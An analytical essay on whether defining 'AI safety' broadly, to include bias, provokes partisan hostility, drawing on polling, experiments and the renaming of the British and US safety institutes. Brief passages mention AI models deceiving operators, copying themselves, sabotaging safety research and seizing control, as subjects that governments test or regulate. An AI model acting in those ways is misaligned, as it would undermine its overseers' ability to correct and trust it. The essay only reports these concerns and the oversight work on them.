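The attendee at the NAIAC meeting feared that including contested issues would spread partisan hostility to the rest of AI safety. Others who complain of dilution fear that lesser harms will draw attention away from the risk of extinction. Researchers can test both claims, because they are about how people react to what they read and hear. The best experiments so far test the reverse of the second claim, the complaint of many AI ethics researchers that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening.

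### Whether one worry crowds out another

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender and registered their hypotheses in advance.

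One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

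The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | First measurement | Repeated in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
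| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the 0.18 rise in concern remained significant. The drop of 0.42 came very close to significance and would have supported the complaint about distraction. But it did not recur in the third study, whose figures are consistent with a true effect between about −0.2 and 0.4. People who had just read about extinction still thought present harms more likely.

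A single reading of five headlines can't show what years of news coverage do, and its effect may fade within days. Participants can also rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a legislature that spends a week on one can't spend that week on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that attention to present harms did not fall as discussion of extinction increased, and sometimes grew. But general excitement about AI may have increased attention to both subjects, and attention to present harms might have grown faster without the competition.

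The dilution argument depends on the opposite effect, that thinking about biased loans and rude chatbots makes people care less about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi could have shown this effect because one of their groups read only about present harms, but their article doesn't estimate how that reading changed ratings of existential risk. Anyone could calculate it from their public data. There may be no published experiment designed to test for this effect.

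Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that publishes on the Effective Altruism Forum, surveyed about 5,600 Americans between February and April 2025 and asked half of them to rate their agreement with several statements from −3 to 3. Some saw a plain statement of concern about problems such as bias and privacy, which scored 1.4 on average. Others saw a version that ranked those problems above more speculative harms, which scored 1.0. A statement that AI poses significant danger scored 1.2. People who agreed with one of these statements tended to agree with the others but not with a call to speed up AI development, so they were not simply agreeing with everything. The results suggest, indirectly, that most people don't see bias and catastrophe as competing concerns. But people who already distrust technology may worry about both, so the correlation doesn't show that hearing about one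 harm increases concern about another.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality, the theme closest to bias, did poorly, and those about existential risk came last.

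Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children because this could create demand for rules that reduce AI risks in general. They found that such messages are popular but did not test whether the demand would extend to severe risks. People worried about dilution should fear most that voters might be satisfied with a law protecting children from chatbots and never ask for one on superintelligence.

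### Support for safety rules by party

Several recent polls compare Democrats and Republicans. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters, recruited in June from opt-in online panels. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a nationally representative Gallup survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) covers 1,330 adult citizens, surveyed in February and March.

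| Survey | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| AI Policy Institute | National-security testing of the most capable models | 56% | 65% |
| AI Policy Institute | Safety standards led by government, not companies | 67% | 61% |
| AI Policy Institute | A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% |
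| AI Policy Institute | Export controls on AI to adversaries | 61% | 72% |
| Vigers and Lall | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |

Democrats and Republicans differed by 0 to 11 points on the AI Policy Institute's 15 measures. The poll's margin of error is 4.2 points for the whole sample, which implies about 10 points for the difference between the parties if the sample had about as many Democrats as Republicans. Only the gap on export controls exceeds that margin. Voters in the same poll differed far more by age, with 41% of those under 35 more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over.

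Annenberg's 24-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but the question's wording encourages people to judge the government's record, and Donald Trump was president in early 2026. A Republican who wants mandatory testing might still defend him. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump, the parties were 65 points apart on AI regulation, the smallest gap among the issues it tested. Even so, a majority of Republicans said the government had done too little.

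These figures count against the strongest version of the attendee's fear. More than two years after Albergotti's article, Republicans were as likely as Democrats to support something called "safety testing". Polls taken at one time can't rule out that Republican support would have been higher if nobody had linked the term to diversity. They also don't show that supporters want the same thing. Vigers and Lall note that Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so one respondent may have been thinking of bioweapons and another of stolen passwords.

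A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 also found that AI was not a polarised issue. Opinions of AI companies, at least, may be becoming polarised. The Washington Times (2026) reported on an annual poll about corporate reputations in which Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats had become much more hostile and Republicans more favourable. If this spreads to AI safety, the hostility may come from a side the attendee did not expect.

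### How wording can create a gap

A poll can show a partisan gap on a subject where the parties agree. Suppose 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans want rules against AI-designed weapons, while 80% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans want rules against bias. A pollster asks one question about rules covering both, and people say yes only if they want both. If the two opinions are unrelated within each party, 60% of Democrats and about 38% of Republicans will say yes. The poll shows a gap of about 22 points, although the parties do not differ on weapons.

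In March 2025, 62% of US voters in Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", and 20% preferred fewer rules. Gallup found 80% support for rules on safety and data security. The word "fair" could explain the difference, but so could the word "strict" and the mention of competitiveness in Change Research's alternative. Most Republicans supported the Change Research rules even with "fair" in the question.

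Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked about safety and bias separately. In the first week of March 2024, less than two weeks after Google explained its Gemini pictures, 1,756 Americans rated from 1 to 7 how important various features were to them in choosing an AI service. Safety, defined as preventing "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content", averaged 5.65, and reducing bias to ensure fairness and equity across groups averaged 5.54.

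Ideology was more strongly linked to views on bias than to views on safety. Each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale went with a drop of 0.11 points in the importance people gave to reducing bias and 0.04 in the importance they gave to safety, though the safety figure was too small to distinguish from zero. Over the whole scale, the drops come to 0.66 points for bias and 0.24 for safety. These figures hold party constant, and the contrast is smaller when party is included. A very liberal person who leans Democratic and a very conservative person who does not would differ by about 0.71 points on bias and 0.40 on safety. Gender divided people on safety more than ideology did, with women rating its importance 0.69 points higher than men.

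Bias was therefore somewhat more divisive than safety, but conservatives did not reject work on it, even while the Gemini pictures were in the news. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's version of "safety" was also a kind of content moderation, which the attendee had given as an example of a political issue. But people were choosing a product for themselves, and some may want a less biased chatbot without wanting a law that requires one.

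Because all respondents rated each feature separately, the survey can't show whether mentioning bias makes people view work on weapons less favourably. That would take a randomised experiment, and there may be no published one.

Experiments on the name "AI safety" are also scarce. Rethink Priorities' *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* found that people generally liked specific causes such as "AI safety" better than broad ideas such as effective altruism. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) found that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" made people more likely to think it cared about their wellbeing, but did not significantly change their other attitudes to it. Neither study compared "AI safety" with "AI security" or "AI ethics".

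The closest comparison of "safety" and "security" wording comes from two AI Policy Institute questions, but it is a weak one because the questions also describe different policies. Support for "national-security testing" was lower than support for mandatory "safety testing" by 7 points among Republicans and 16 among Democrats. Republicans favoured the security version more than Democrats did, but mostly because Democratic support for it was so much lower than for the safety version. These results give governments little reason to expect that renaming their AI safety institutes will widen support.

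*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment now under way and registered to run from August to November 2026, may reveal more about trade-offs. Researchers prompt participants to think about different parts of their identity, such as their economic position. Participants then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI, and say how much they support policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. Because the sum is fixed, participants who give more to one organisation must give less to another, which ratings don't require.

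### From opinion to legislation

Politicians differ from their voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which Republican officials were less supportive than Democratic officials of bias audits for hiring software (by 0.386 points), government regulation of AI in general (0.363), rules to keep AI "safe, robust, and fair" (0.307), and taxes on companies that use robots (0.298). If the answer scales were comparable, the party gap on bias audits was only slightly larger than the gap on regulation in general. This fits the argument in "AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause" that a movement makes enemies as soon as it asks for regulation, whatever else it talks about.

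In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislative offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined debates over AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Legislators often cooperated across party lines in those years, even on regulation. AI was not yet identified with either party, and sponsors could choose which established policy area to link it to. For example, a sponsor of a law on AI in hiring might present it as a matter of fair treatment at work or of good business practice, and win different allies with each.

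Later the opportunities narrowed. Jacobson and colleagues give three reasons: AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions, lobbyists became better organised, and proposals moved from mild measures to stronger ones. The first reason supports the attendee's view, since racial bias is one of those subjects. The other two would also have applied to a bill about bioweapons. The case studies include only laws that passed, so they leave out any bill that failed because of partisan hostility. Only about 2% of the legislators invited to the survey took part.

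Few voters rank AI among the most important issues, which helps explain the gap between voters and legislators. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which people placed it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, and argue that officials and organised interests mostly decide policy on such low-priority issues. A Republican legislator could therefore vote against mandatory safety testing, which 72% of Republican voters support, without losing many votes over it.

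## What happened to government bodies with broad and narrow remits

The US body that tests AI models and its British counterpart both date from November 2023, when their governments defined AI safety broadly and included bias. Both governments dropped bias from their definitions in 2025. Britain's Labour government renamed its institute in February of that year, and in June a Republican administration took the word "safety" out of the US body's name, although Republican voters support mandatory safety testing as often as Democrats do.

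The British institute was well funded both before and after its remit was narrowed, and the American one was poorly funded throughout. This is not what we would expect if a broad definition provoked hostility to work on preventing catastrophe, since both bodies should then have suffered while their remits were broad and recovered once they were narrow.

### A broad definition and a narrow summit

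The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, sorts the risks of advanced AI into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms include false information, lost jobs and bias. Misuse covers cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and biological or chemical weapons. People might lose control because they hand more and more decisions to AI systems, or because the systems seek influence.

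The officials' paper connected bias to its other subjects. It noted that deleting race and gender from the training data seldom works, since a model can infer them from names and locations. According to the paper, discrimination by a biased model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because its developers did not intend it.

The UK government left bias off the main agenda of its AI Safety Summit. Its introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), acknowledged that AI safety had no agreed definition and proposed a broad one, "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", including psychological and economic harms. But the summit would focus more narrowly on misuse and loss of control, because the OECD, the Council of Europe and national regulators were already working on bias, misinformation and automation.

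The institute that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak founded that month had a wider job than the summit. LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* recalls his promise that it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out four areas for testing in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023):

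- abilities that help criminals and terrorists, such as hacking or chemistry
- effects on society, including privacy, psychological harm, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

Nelson's complaint that Britain had narrowed the subject therefore applies more to the summit than to the institute. But DSIT limited the institute in other ways. It would study the most advanced models and specialised systems with a high potential for harm, so it would probably never have examined an ordinary bank's loan model. It was not a regulator and would not certify systems as safe. The government had already put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute, and promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long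 as the need continued.

### Britain changes "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced the new name, AI Security Institute (AISI), at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to his department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study the most serious risks, and a new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

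Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Neither statement fits the 2023 plan, which listed bias as a subject for testing. They fit better with the evaluations the institute had published by then, which dealt mostly with hacking, biology, chemistry, safeguards and the ability of AI agents to act alone. Ministers may have dropped a subject that the institute had hardly begun to test.

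Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Other parts of his department would deal with bias, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on checking AI products. He also wrote that future dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, so the new name did not exclude Yudkowsky's fear. He justified the change by saying that it matched what the public expected of such an institute, and did not claim that work on bias had made enemies for the institute.

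A wish to please Washington and attract investment would also explain the change well, although no minister gave that reason in public. Three days before Kyle spoke, US Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit not to be too cautious about AI, and Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle "struck a very similar note". Kyle also used the occasion to announce an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and presented safety as a help to economic growth.

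The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections to the new remit from experts including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. UKTN (2025) reported that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change disappointing and accused the department of downgrading its standards.

The institute's later work is broader than its name suggests. AISI's research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control and autonomy, but also "human influence", meaning the use of AI to change people's views, and "societal resilience". In April 2026 its researchers published a study of how the wording of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter the user, a topic that a national security service would probably not study. They also published tests of whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. Bias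 is no longer on the list of research areas, but several other social questions are.

### The American institute

The American remit was broader still, at least on paper. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, according to Wang, covers everything from civil rights and labour disruption to biosecurity and foreign actors who train models. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute in a London speech, where she argued that some people already face threats that feel existential to them. Her examples included a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes and a young father whom the police wrongly jail because of biased facial recognition.

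Harris extended both "safety" and "existential" from the survival of the species to one person's life. Wang reads her remark as asking "safety for whom?" and thinks it challenged a summit focused mostly on extinction and technical rules. He calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term that lets different groups cooperate because each can interpret it in its own way. Biden's order is a good example, because civil rights lawyers and biosecurity experts could both support it.

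The US AI Safety Institute was small and cautious. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal technical standards agency, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. That May, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) urged it to take a broad view of safety. But judging by its tests, its remit was narrow. In November it formed a group of government agencies to test models for national security risks, and in December it and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model on biology, hacking and software development.

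### Republicans and "woke AI"

Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, published in 2024, compared "AI safety" with "election integrity", which everyone supports and each side defines differently. It traced the partisan quarrel to guardrails, the filters that companies add to chatbots after training. When a filter meant to prevent all-white pictures of professionals produced Black founding fathers, people on the right took it as proof that the companies were "woke". Elon Musk, who considers a chatbot unsafe if it withholds an offensive truth, led an effort to make "AI safety" mean removing such filters.

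That summer the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas". Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reports that his administration cancelled the rule requiring developers to share safety test results with the government.

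That rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than almost any model had used in 2023, and had nothing to do with diversity. Developers had to report, among other things, whether tests showed that their models could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy themselves. The attendee at the NAIAC meeting had feared exactly this, that a quarrel over political content would harm the work against bioweapons. But one of the two reasons Republicans gave for repealing the order was about innovation, and it would have applied to the reporting rule even if Biden had never mentioned civil rights.

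Vance gave the same two reasons in Paris. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He advised governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, because the rules may protect it from competitors. He recalled an image generator that had drawn George Washington as Black, and promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias.

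*Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from a new agreement for the outside partners of its AI Safety Institute, and had instead asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He told it to study cyber, biological and chemical risks, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign rules that burden American companies.

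On 23 July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that instructed NIST to remove misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. The plan also assigned CAISI to test advanced models for national security risks and called for investment in interpretability and control. This combination of testing and research is close to the definition of AI safety that some critics of dilution might have chosen.

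On the same day, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it counts diversity, equity and inclusion among the ideologies to avoid. The order mentions an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the founding fathers.

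AI policy therefore remained political, but the administration's concern shifted from whether a model treats racial groups unfairly to whether it leans left. That September, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and counted how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. The results may be useful, but this was an assessment of political content, which people who wanted a narrower definition had hoped to leave out.

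### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so the British argument over the institute's name would be hard to have in Chinese. An English translator has to choose one meaning, and the choice can make the same official seem concerned with either engineering or censorship.

The best-known Chinese standard is TC260-003, which the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued in February 2024. It sets out what companies must check before they offer a chatbot or image generator to the public. An annex lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers breaches of "core socialist values", including content that incites people to subvert the state or damages the country's image. The second covers discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, sex, age, region or health. The other three cover commercial wrongs such as theft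 of trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccurate answers in services that need accuracy.

The standard requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each political or discriminatory risk and 20 for each of the others. Staff who check a random 1,000 of the model's answers must find at least 90% acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and heroes. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The limit on needless refusals resembles what Röttger and colleagues measured with XSTest, although here the regulator wants to keep chatbots from dodging questions about China.

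This document lists eight political risks and nine discriminatory ones, so a company must write at least 400 questions about politics and 450 about discrimination. It has more about bias than anything the British institute has published since 2025.

The same committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2024, also covers the danger that AI systems might one day gather resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. Chinese officials thus use the word "safety" to cover censorship, discrimination and human extinction.

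China's standard shows the risk of a broad definition. Once officials may count any harmful content as unsafe, the government decides what is harmful and can use "safety" to silence its critics. Axios predicted in 2024 that governments would present their own agendas as risk reduction, and Trump's order on "woke AI" is a milder case than the Chinese one. China can't show whether a broad remit provokes partisan hostility, because no opposition party can campaign against the standard. It also offers no useful budget comparison, because the committee writes rules and does not run a public testing institute.

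### The White House accord

By the summer of 2026, American officials could no longer treat AI risk as a fashionable worry of the left, because AI agents had broken into other people's computers. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recounts that Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June that lets the government examine advanced models before their release. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

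Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers in the 308-word accord. Companies will monitor their models during training and use, for alignment and for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and will keep them from hacking. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor will check it again, and an independent committee of each company's board will read the reports and make sure the company fixes any faults. On 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for these measures. Companies have until the end of the month to hire their auditors.

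The accord does not mention fairness, misinformation or offensive language. It covers roughly what Yudkowsky and the NAIAC attendee wanted "AI safety" to mean, and Trump signed it. The narrow definition won, but the companies police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "no substitute for hard law".

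In AlgoSoc's article on the Bletchley summit, *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, calls a safe frontier model "an oxymoron", because software that nobody fully understands cannot be certified as safe. The article describes an American peanut company whose products tested positive for salmonella. Its chief executive ordered new tests until one came back negative, and nine people died. An auditor hired and paid by the company it tests can face similar pressure to produce a passing result, whether it is checking for pathogens or bad hiring decisions.

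Trump also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence", as far as the law allows. In US government documents, Bostrom's term may now refer to simple tools such as a chatbot that helps people find a form, although people who feared extinction had reason to think that this term, at least, was too exact to dilute.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has run the center since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center no longer published its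 reports on AI systems. In October, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

### Before and after

| | Britain, 2023–24 | Britain, 2025–26 | United States, 2023–24 | United States, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | AI Safety Institute | CAISI, then CAISSI |
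| Bias | One of its test subjects | Left to other officials | Part of Biden's wider order | "Ideological bias" only |
| Money | £100 million to start | About £66 million a year | Up to $10 million in 2024 | $10 million a year |
| Staff | Over 30 technical researchers by May 2024 | Over 100 technical staff | One director for a year | Two directors in 2026, neither for long |
| Main tests | Weapons, hacking, safeguards, autonomy | The same, plus crime, alignment and influence | Biology, hacking, software | Hacking, biology, chemistry, foreign models |
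| Published results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stopped by August 2026 |

The British figures come from different years and measure different things. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government gave AISI £240 million in 2025. Mint's *AI oversight* gives an annual figure of about £66 million and calls the institute the best-funded agency of its kind. DSIT says in its annual report for 2025–26 that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

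The British institute's broad remit did not weaken its tests on the most severe risks. The institute had money and staff from the beginning and put them into weapons and hacking, although its founding document also listed discrimination. That counts against Albergotti's prediction that an organisation with too many subjects will neglect the gravest ones. But this is only one case, and officials had protected the work on severe risks by choosing priorities within a broad definition.

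### Whether breadth caused the hostility

Hostility to "woke AI" had real effects. The Republican platform, Vance's speech, the changes at NIST and the July 2025 order all mention ideology, and at least two of them use Google's pictures as evidence. Someone who wanted to protect AI safety from this quarrel in 2023 would have been right to keep image diversity out of the concept.

But opponents attacked narrow proposals too. California's bill SB 1047, which Wang uses as his example of the narrow approach, dealt mainly with AI models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Large technology companies, investors and several Democrats in Congress fought it, and opponents could argue that it would hurt the industry without mentioning diversity. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought it was too narrow, since it covered models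 based on their size, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions.

The clearest evidence comes from the American center, which by the summer of 2025 no longer worked on bias or had "safety" in its name. Its 2026 budget was still $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's, and it had lost two directors and stopped publishing. This suggests that its opponents had objected to more than its work on bias. Narrowing may have saved the center from abolition, though critics of dilution had hoped for more than that. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican.

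The change of government explains more than the breadth of a body's remit does. Trump ended Biden's order within hours of taking office and has preferred voluntary arrangements ever since. In Britain the party in power also changed, in July 2024, but Labour kept its predecessor's institute under its old name for seven months and then gave it more money. The institute's founding document listed systemic discrimination among its concerns, but the British parties did not treat it as belonging to one side, and it faced no comparable attack. A broad remit alone therefore cannot explain what happened in Washington.

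Commercial interests and competition with China favoured the same policy as Trump's politics. The Los Angeles Times describes investors at a San Francisco event in October 2026 who expected the government's hands-off approach to raise profits, especially in defence. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz organised the event, and its head advises Trump on science and technology. Trump says that free development is the key to winning the race with China. Both profit and competition with China are arguments against any costly safety rule, and they would apply more strongly to a rule on the most powerful models than to one on loan software.

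Industry is no longer on one side, however. In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace, and OpenAI has asked for more money for the US center. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Trump dismisses such concerns as fearmongering, putting him at odds with industry leaders and members of Congress. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

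The accusations of 2026 mostly differ from those of 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warns that companies may use safety concerns to win rules that form a "moat" against competitors, although he is also investigating several of them over consumer risks. According to *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026), critics think the campaign for guardrails is meant to sideline American companies that favour open models. Vance had already said something similar in Paris. Removing bias from the definition will not win over people who call safety a trick by large companies, and may make them more suspicious, since the narrow definition concerns products that only large companies can build.

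"Woke" is still used as an insult. In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a radical-left, woke company because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Neither restriction concerned diversity or offensive language. The case supports Krueger's suspicion that opponents use the word against any limits they dislike, and it gives researchers little reason to think they can avoid the label by choosing their subjects carefully.

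### What narrowing gained and lost

The British institute gained clearer tasks and closer partners. It now works with the Home Office on crime and with defence scientists on weapons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that Leung also became a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September 2026. The institute had more money for alignment too, and the Alignment Project, a fund it runs, had reached £27 million by February 2026. The new name probably helped with the police and the military. But ministers justified the extra £120 million in October 2026 by citing cyberattacks and biological threats, two days after governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found serious flaws in the programming language PHP. A body still called the AI Safety Institute could have made the same case for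 more money.

Britain lost its plan to test advanced models for discrimination. Kyle said his department would deal with bias elsewhere, but the Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people who develop remedies, and the other programme he mentioned checks how the economy adopts AI. As he described them, neither would examine a new model from OpenAI or Google for biased outputs, as the institute had intended to do. The loss is smaller if the institute would never have run those tests.

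A body with a narrow remit can also fail within that remit. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons, in a debate published by Westminster Brief, that the institute's early testing had not prevented Musk's chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. She asked whether testing should become compulsory, noting that even Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, now wanted that. The minister answered that many of the images were already illegal. The renamed institute studies sexual abuse among other crimes, but it has no power to stop a release, and a broader remit would not have given it that power.

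Wang objects more generally to the emphasis on national security. When American officials restrict exports of advanced chips to China, they can present the policy as AI safety because it limits who can build powerful systems. People worried about extinction can then support the same measure as people worried about Chinese power. Wang points out that hostility between the two countries may raise the risk of catastrophe, for example by encouraging both to hurry, and that people overlook this danger once the policy counts as safety. He thinks terms such as "catastrophic risk" can serve particular commercial and political interests and close down debate.

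His argument applies well to Washington since 2025, where officials cite the race with China both as a reason to leave companies alone and as a reason to test Chinese models. It applies less well to Britain, where the institute tests American models and publishes much of what it finds. But Biden's order, which defined safety broadly, also included measures against foreign rivals, so a broad definition does not prevent this use of the word "safety".

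Secrecy is the drawback of a narrow remit that is hardest to avoid. An auditor can publish a finding that a model refuses loans to Black applicants, and publicity may help correct the problem. A tester who learns how a model helps make a pathogen can't publish the details. AISI says that it cannot reveal all its methods and aims because its work is sensitive. As a body spends more of its time on such dangers, the public has to take more of its work on trust, so its independence matters more.

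The Associated Press compared CAISSI, the American center, with the agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards for manufacturers. CAISSI has an acting director, has been told informally to report to the White House, and cannot set compulsory standards. Some people who know the center told the AP that being close to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Others feared that officials would soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, which outsiders could not detect without published reports.
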